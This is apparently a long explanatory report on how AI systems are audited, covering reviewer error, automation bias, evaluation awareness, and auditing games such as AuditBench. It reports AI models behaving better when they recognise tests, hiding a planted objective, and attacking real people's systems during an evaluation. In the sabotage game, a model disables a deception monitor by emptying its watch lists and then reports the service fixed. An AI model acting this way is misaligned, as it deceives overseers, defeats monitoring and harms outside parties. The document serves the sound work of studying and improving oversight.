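Reviewers sometimes disagree even when both understand the case and the rule. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images for harm. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale like kappa's, partly because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had already disagreed. Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' demographics. A woman gave a higher harm rating than a man with a probability of 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher one than a white rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another nearly 40% more than they did with everyone else.

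These gaps are real but small, so much of the disagreement must have been within groups. The gaps between men and women and between Black and white raters also shrank when raters estimated how harmful *others* would find an image. An auditor could therefore ask reviewers both whether they object themselves and whether a reasonable applicant would.

The most practical way to separate error from moral disagreement is to show dissenters the exchange and the criterion again. Someone who skipped a sentence or misremembered the rule will usually change their answer, while someone with a real objection will explain it. The explanation may show that the rule is flawed. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human checker dismissed some of an AI agent's file edits as immaterial, although the rubric counted any edit. The paper attributes this to misreading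 the rubric. That is correct under the rubric as written, but a sensible person ignoring trivial edits is also some evidence that the rubric is too broad.

A majority vote hides any real difference that remains among panel members. If 70% of a panel find the assistant's answers about workplace adjustments respectful, and most of the other 30% are disabled, the auditor should report the split. The employer most needs to know who disagreed, and "passed by majority" would leave that out.

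### Rare violations and tired readers

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers have found miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

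These are visual tasks, and the effect may be larger or smaller for someone reading text. If reviewers did miss 30% of violations, an auditor would need about 4,300 clean readings to support a claim that 3,000 would support if reviewers missed none. The effect also undermines the usual way of qualifying reviewers, because a candidate who catches 93% of violations in a test where half the cases are violations may do much worse on live exchanges, where only 1 in 1,000 is a violation.

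In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. Another explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner. If drifting attention is the main cause, shorter shifts would probably help more than an instruction to read more thoroughly.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any particular failure gets through. The records may not show this fatigue, because the log would still list every case as reviewed.

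### Deference to the machine

A reviewer who can see the assistant's own ranking, or an AI's opinion of an exchange, may adopt it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook what the machine didn't flag. Errors of omission are especially dangerous in an audit that uses software to pick out suspicious exchanges, because reviewers may read the rest less carefully.

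*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people defer to AI advice in hiring. Its 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, people chose the two groups at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations moderately favoured one group, people's choices closely matched them. When the recommendations for a high-status job all favoured one group, people favoured that group about 90% of the time. The advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor.

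Experts also defer to AI suggestions, though less than inexperienced people do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used specialists doing tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Incentives and effort matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken label when doing so took extra effort.

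Independence from the AI isn't enough for good judgment either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with either fair or discriminatory AI advice. The EU Policy Lab reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice (2024) and that they were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice (2025). These findings are compatible, since someone who pays little attention to advice won't distinguish good from bad. The professionals didn't defer to the AI, but they were still poor safeguards because their own biases continued to influence their decisions.

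### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring oversight fails to help and also does harm, because it creates false security about systems that perhaps nobody should be using. He thinks training doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't remove automation bias. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

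Green's own article contains the best counterexample to his argument. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool, so people can sometimes do what the policies require. His argument still seems strong against requiring human review by law without checking whether people can do it.

Green writes about people who oversee individual decisions. Auditors have some advantages over them, since they can set their own pace and judge a case without seeing the AI's decision. But a rule that people must audit AI also assumes that they are able to do the job, so anyone who relies on such an audit should ask for the reviewers' measured error rates.

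### Work that reviewers can't assess unaided

In the cases so far, the reviewer could in principle see the violation on the page, but much of what AI systems now produce is too long or too specialised for that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use an AI agent to write short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct program, yet participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

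Skill in the subject helped, with beginners resolving 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Longer reading doesn't necessarily cause better detection, since fixing a defect takes time too, but an auditor should be suspicious of a reviewer who passes difficult cases quickly. A reviewer's confidence is almost no guide to whether their judgment is correct.

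Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people checking an agent's step-by-step log missed small errors with large effects. When the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An auditor who relied on reviewers' opinions of the new interface would have overrated it.

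Sometimes there is too much evidence for a person to check. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) considers public defenders who use AI to search police video. A case that once had one dashboard recording may now have twelve streams, and checking the AI's summary properly means watching hours of footage, which defeats the purpose of using AI. Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly says that when a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody could sift through them to see whether an output was wrong.

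For the hiring assistant, this means a general reviewer can judge whether an answer was rude, but probably not whether the assistant correctly assessed a foreign nursing qualification. For those cases, the auditor needs a nurse or someone from the licensing body, and should mark the cases as unassessed if neither is available.

### What people do well

People can notice a problem that nobody thought to list. Suppose a reviewer is checking whether the assistant asks about health, and sees that it addresses older women as "dear". No criterion mentions this, so a checker limited to the criteria would pass those exchanges. Rival airlines spotted the problem with the SABRE booking system in a similar way.

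People can also weigh a rule against its purpose, as with the applicant in a wheelchair whom the assistant asked about step-free access. Im's transcripts give some evidence that people can do the careful reading this takes. The two reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking, often in a pleasant conversation. The main AI judge passed all 11. The strongest model tested passed six. When it had the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. The human reviewers had time, the full policy and a meeting to settle disputes, which most reviewers of live systems lack.

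A good reviewer also recognises when there isn't enough evidence to judge a case. The checker in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* marked two cases "can't tell" because the transcript didn't contain enough to decide. Audit forms should offer that answer, since without it reviewers must record a pass or a fail even when they don't know.

Finally, auditors can interview the people affected. Suppose the assistant politely tells an applicant that a post has been filled. Every reviewer passes the answer, but the applicant saw the same post advertised again the next morning. Only an auditor who interviews rejected applicants would learn that the answer was false. Auditors can't estimate the violation rate from these interviews, because people with complaints are more willing to talk, but they can learn what to look for in the log.

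### What reduces reviewer error

Double reading is the oldest remedy, and its value depends on how the auditor combines the verdicts. Suppose two reviewers have the error rates from the beginning of this section and make mistakes independently. If one flag is enough, they catch 99% of violations but produce nearly 20,000 false flags in the million exchanges. If the second reviewer reads only what the first flagged, and both must agree, they catch about eight of the ten violations and produce roughly 100 false flags. That second reading takes about 830 hours.

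The weak point of having two people review each case is that their errors may not be independent. Two reviewers who both overlook subtle violations will pass the same ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on double reading of rare targets as inconclusive, citing one study that found it helps and another that found it doesn't.

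Becker and colleagues' remedy is to plant known targets among the real cases and tell people afterwards whether they found them. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of displays. They missed fewer real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 planted ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a further experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the planted targets mostly helped them find whichever letter the researchers had planted more often.

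An auditor could plant invented violations among the assistant's exchanges in the same way, which would also measure the catch rate. A reviewer who finds 90 of 100 planted violations probably has a true catch rate between about 83% and 94%, at least for violations like the planted ones. But planting questions about health would probably do little to help reviewers detect ageist remarks, and nothing to help them detect problems nobody has listed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, increased false alarms. Each extra percentage point of false flags would add 10,000 flags a day.

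Feedback on real mistakes may help too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the increase. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did not improve overall after a visible failure.

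The simplest measure against deference is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Training on bias looks less promising. When Wilson and colleagues had people take a test of unconscious bias before screening résumés, the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

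Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. Im's two reviewers disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 transcripts, then met to resolve every dispute and wrote a justification for each. The process produced a complete set of answers, and writing down reasons probably catches plain oversights. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. The more senior or stubborn person may win, and one of the two reviewers was Im. Im kept the original verdicts, so readers can see how much of the final agreement came from the meeting.

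Pooled judgements can be useful even when individual ones are unreliable. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* often disagreed, but replacing a dataset's original labels with theirs raised a safety classifier's average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false flags, from 0.800 to 0.811. This small gain came on borderline cases, where a single reviewer's judgement is least reliable.

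## Systems that behave differently when they are being audited

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes sees only what the hiring assistant does during the audit, while the employer wants to know how it treats everyone else. To infer that from the audit, the auditor has to assume that the vendor supplied the same system for testing that it runs for applicants, and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The second assumption always holds for financial accounts, because the entries in a ledger stay the same whoever reads them.

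Discussing its own audits of models, Anthropic writes that how much an alarming transcript should change its view of the risk depends partly on "whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one". It chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but considers this far from sufficient.

A clean sample can be nearly worthless if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of an auditor's test exchanges as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor reads 3,000 exchanges, finds no violations and puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 1 in 1,000. But only 300 of those exchanges are evidence of ordinary behaviour, so the bound should be 1 in 100. If the assistant recognised every test, no number of clean exchanges could put a bound on its ordinary violation rate.

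### When the company supplies something different

A company can give an auditor the wrong system without meaning to, for example by setting up a test copy with last month's instructions or without the usual filters. Claude Fable 5 is a fully disclosed example of how far a service can differ from the model it is built on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When a query touches on certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless queries.

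An auditor who tested only the underlying model would therefore learn nothing about some of the replies customers get. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower than its less restricted twin on a programming benchmark, although the tasks were unrelated to the topics the safeguards cover. In Anthropic's own attack tests, according to paddo, every successful attack got through on the fallback model, so an audit of the main model alone would have missed them all.

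Anthropic announced the arrangement, so an auditor could ask to test the whole service. A company that wanted to deceive an auditor wouldn't announce it, and in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, an auditor who saw only outputs could barely tell that a developer had swapped some of them. The auditor of the hiring assistant could open an ordinary account without telling the vendor, put the same questions to it and to the test copy, and compare the answers. The auditor could also check the vendor's record of which model it used against the AI developer's bills. This second check works only if the AI developer cooperates, but it gives the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the vendor.

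### Transluce's study of who is asking

An audit can mislead even when the company supplies the right system, because a model can respond to signs of who is using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *user awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They worked mainly with Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the email address of the user's account. They varied the address, a folder name and a short memory file with the user's name and job, and kept the tasks the same.

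The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of a familiar name from that of an employer. Each identity got about 100 items per task. In one task, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would actually do it. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, graded an AI's answer out of ten, and replied to requests that sounded harmful but might be innocent. The user's name shouldn't affect any of these responses.

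The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence was lower with the well-known AI people than with ordinary users, by 1.4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 1.5 on the exam questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It refused borderline requests about as often, but was 10 percentage points more likely to reason before replying to them. The invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

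Some individual names had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the distribution for ordinary users. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to treat Emily Bender's as suspicious. Two auditors with those names who sent identical requests would have measured rates of suspicion 21 points apart. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects. This is a problem because they are among the people most likely to be asked to audit a model. Zhong and colleagues think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

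They then compared Askell's name with ordinary ones on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence on the dilemmas was lower under Askell's name in 22 models, significantly so in 16, and no model shifted significantly the other way. The user's identity often appeared in older models' written reasoning, including 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. It appeared in under 3% of cases for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models. When the researchers switched reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 5, Askell's name still lowered its confidence by about 5 points. As with the résumé-screening bias described earlier, an auditor can detect the effect only by comparing many answers, in this case answers given under different names. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really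 know how to solve it as a field."

The study probably overstates how much this matters for a typical audit. The researchers chose their tasks after a pilot and dropped several that showed no effect, mostly tasks with fairly objective answers. Two of the four main tasks also measured what Claude predicted about itself rather than what it did. In another experiment, three of four detailed marking schemes removed the gap in grades. So an auditor has more reason to worry about a criterion such as respectfulness than about whether the hiring assistant asked a question about health.

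Auditors can't solve the problem by avoiding a few famous names. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the study on another company's model, GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name had the largest effect and Askell's ranked 45th. The auditor of the hiring assistant would do better to write like an ordinary applicant, from an ordinary email address, than from an account in the audit firm's name.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

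User awareness is closely related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of pre-release test runs. Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

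The first figure counts every run in which the possibility came up. The second counts only transcripts in which Anthropic's interpretability tools found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and a judge connected those signs to a choice the model made. Even the second figure doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently outside a test.

According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The company still rates the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Without an estimate, outsiders can't tell how much to discount the test results.

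Recognising a test is harmless if the model then does what it would have done anyway. If the hiring assistant noticed that an application was fake but ranked it exactly as it would a real one, the impact ratio measured in the audit would still be accurate.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, compared how AI agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which was helpful if the stated purpose was correct and harmful if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest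 gaps between tests and real use.

A newer model may be more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

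Other evidence suggests that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks is being tested than on whether it notices a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of safety prompts. When the reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability, the model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply. An auditor who recorded only whether the model suspected a test would have missed this difference.

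A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse almost any behaviour by calling the situation a test.

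Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. Both organisations had unusually good access and could not settle the question, so an employer who can only log in and use a model has little chance of doing so.

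### Can auditors make the test harder to recognise?

One approach is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a research assistant job at an AI company, and the models couldn't reliably tell the simulation from real use. They also measured how often the models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test and, separately, how well the models could identify a test when asked. But the models included Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not hold for current models.

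Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with a model's unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated. They could then suppress the internal signs of that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Zhuang and Aranguri's results are a reason for caution, because such interventions usually treat evaluation awareness as a single quantity. Suppressing the wrong part of it could change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to real use.

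### Sampling real use

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, doesn't think auditors can rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt isn't convinced by human review of random interactions, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Chiodo is right if the auditor wants to know how often the hiring assistant insults applicants now. The auditor can estimate that from a random sample of live exchanges, without assuming anything about how the assistant behaves in tests, although measuring rare violations still requires an enormous sample. Models also seem to suspect a test less often in ordinary use. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude models showed unspoken signs of this suspicion in 16% of safety tests but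 less than 1% of normal use.

Steinhardt's objection is decisive for anything that hasn't happened yet. If the employer plans to let the assistant conduct interviews next month, the auditor has no live interviews to sample now, and by the time some exist, the assistant's mistakes may already have harmed applicants. The auditor has to invent difficult interviews beforehand and accept that the model may recognise them as tests. An auditor therefore needs invented tests to look for new problems and live samples to measure how common the known ones are.

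Gradual release is a reasonable compromise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that controlling such models should depend less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live records and repeated authorisation. If the employer first offered AI interviews to 1% of applicants, auditors could read real interviews while few people were at risk.

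Unannounced checks are useful against a company that might prepare a special version for the auditor. They do much less about a model that detects tests, because it does so from the content of the exchange, not from advance notice. Long-running checks help with both problems. An auditor who submits 30 applications a day for 100 days will notice if the vendor changes the system halfway through, and the applications will stand out less among the real ones than 3,000 sent in an afternoon.

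Auditors can also compare test results with deployment records, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Suppose the assistant gives improper answers to 1 in 1,000 invented questions but to 3 in 1,000 real ones. The auditor could then give the test copy a large sample of the real questions. If the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, the invented questions were probably too easy or too obviously artificial. If it stays at 1 in 1,000, the test copy probably differs from the system that applicants use.

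This comparison depends on complete records, and even a developer searching its own records can miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no others as serious.

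## Blind tests of human, automated and combined audits

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's second search of its records missed a fifth serious break-in. Every audit of a real system has this problem, because a clean report looks the same whether the system has no faults or the auditor missed some.

An auditing game is a blind experiment that removes this uncertainty. One group of researchers prepares a model with a known flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is examine the model and report what they find. The organisers can then count what the auditors missed. Planting violations among the exchanges a reviewer reads works in the same way, but it checks only how well the reviewer spots violations while reading, whereas a game also checks whether the auditors chose good tests, used their access well and drew the right conclusion.

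Suppose experimenters make ten copies of the hiring assistant and alter four of them to mark down applicants who mention a trade union. If the auditors identify three of the four and wrongly accuse one of the other six, their catch rate is 75% and their false-alarm rate is 17%. An audit of a live product can't produce either figure, so games are the most direct test of whether people, machines or a combination can audit a system successfully.

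### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known auditing game with human auditors. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it had learned reward models score highly, including things they score highly by mistake. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which are separate AI systems that score answers by imitating human judgement. The chatbot had dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and it wouldn't admit their cause when asked.

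Four teams of researchers investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After some open-ended work, the organisers told them about one of 52 habits and asked them to identify its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Collecting oddities was therefore not enough to succeed. Three of the four teams gave the right answer.

The three winning teams could search a sample of the model's training data, and the losing team couldn't. The winners found a small set of documents about the supposed errors of reward models, and could then read the full list there or get it from the model. The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. That researcher used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning located the documents equally well.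 The autoencoder was more useful when the investigation started from a single odd recipe. Searching the data for similar text returned more recipes, while the autoencoder found features about reward models' errors.

This is good evidence that outside-the-box access, which includes training data, helps auditors. It isn't conclusive, because only one team went without the data and that team may have been weaker or unlucky. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that real flaws may not come with a small set of documents that explains them. If the hiring assistant undervalues older nurses because of faint patterns in millions of web pages, auditors won't find the cause in any single file.

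### Automated auditors in the same game

People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, so each repeat needs new players, whereas software can start afresh. In July 2025 Anthropic presented three automated auditors, one of which played the hidden-objective game with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It won 13% of the time. One weakness was that it fixated on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

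Pooling attempts helps less than it would if they were independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). Even then, someone or something would still have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

The human teams seem to have done better, winning all three attempts in which they had the training data. But three attempts is a small sample. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, solving (1 − p)^3 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on these teams' miss rate p, so their true success rate could be as low as 37%. The game is therefore fairly convincing evidence that skilled people beat a single run of the 2025 auditor, but not that they beat the pooled version.

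The second automated auditor built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third held hundreds of conversations at once in search of anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. The automated auditors did best when someone told them what to look for, although the three tasks were too different for a strict comparison. The hidden-objective score may also overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers had used that game while developing it.

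Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a harder version of the game, in which auditors got no training data. The human team that had tried this version had failed. Using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable sentences, an auditor found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. That is real progress, but a clean report from an auditor who fails more than five times in six can't give an employer much reassurance.

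### One researcher and 2,100 transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an audit that combined a human auditor with an automated one. They prepared five versions of a Claude model, three of which sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's work. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, then ran the company's usual pre-release tests on the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

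He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by emptying the program's lists of what to look for, then reported that the service was fixed.

At five minutes each, 2,100 transcripts would take 175 hours to read, and two hours is enough for 24. Bowman managed because he read the transcripts that Petri had scored highest for worrying behaviour. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

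Without him, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they intended sabotage, and its scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged this evidence. But the evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into an overall summary and a set of average scores. The harmless models in this game were also much more erratic than the Claude model Anthropic had released, and they produced many mildly suspicious transcripts.

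An average can hide such evidence. Suppose a harmless model gets an average score of 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour across 2,000 transcripts. A saboteur behaves the same way except in ten transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 2, so its average is 2.04. If individual scores typically vary by 1.5 points, the averages of two identical models would often differ by 0.04 through chance. Someone who sorted the transcripts by score and read the top ten would see the sabotage within an hour.

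Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits still need a human in the loop. The experiment supports this for the auditor they had, but it doesn't show that a human must read the transcripts. Another AI model could sort them by score and reread the worst, and an automated auditor that listed its worst cases next to its averages might have exposed all three. The researchers also say their automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the released one.

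The test was fairly easy in other ways. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and they also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The researchers expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because the evidence would lie in its average performance. An auditor who read only the worst transcripts would miss that evidence.

### AuditBench

Five models are too few to show which methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. No human auditors took part. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

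| Tool the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied scraps of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

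Some tools made the investigator worse. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time trying to investigate those faults. When given Petri's summaries, it started to investigate whatever they mentioned. It identified models' tendency to give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

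The investigator often had evidence of a behaviour but failed to identify it. One model became more cheerful as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for ordinary sycophancy. In other cases, a tool supplied the clue the investigator needed. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator had rarely found the behaviour through chat, but with this clue identified it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

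The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones now exist, so the success rates are a poor guide to what the best automated auditors can do today. But the rates are also generous in one way, because an auditor who gave an employer ten guesses, nine of them wrong, wouldn't have given it a usable finding. And since every model had a planted behaviour, the rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

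Results also depended heavily on which models were audited. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had validated a method on the easiest group would have badly overestimated how well it worked on the hardest.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since achieved 59% on the same benchmark with an add-on that gets a model to describe its own learned behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. AuditBench reported 58.0% for its own best tool, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. On a copy of the model from the hidden-objective game, the add-on got the model to report 16 of its 52 habits, but never the objective behind them. An employer might learn that its assistant marks down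 part-time applicants, career breaks and foreign addresses, but not that these habits share a cause or that the assistant has others.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Whether these figures apply to real audits depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely, because deliberately adding one behaviour changes only a small part of a model. But the organisers of these games made several of the models unusually unlikely to disclose their flaws, which makes those models harder to audit.

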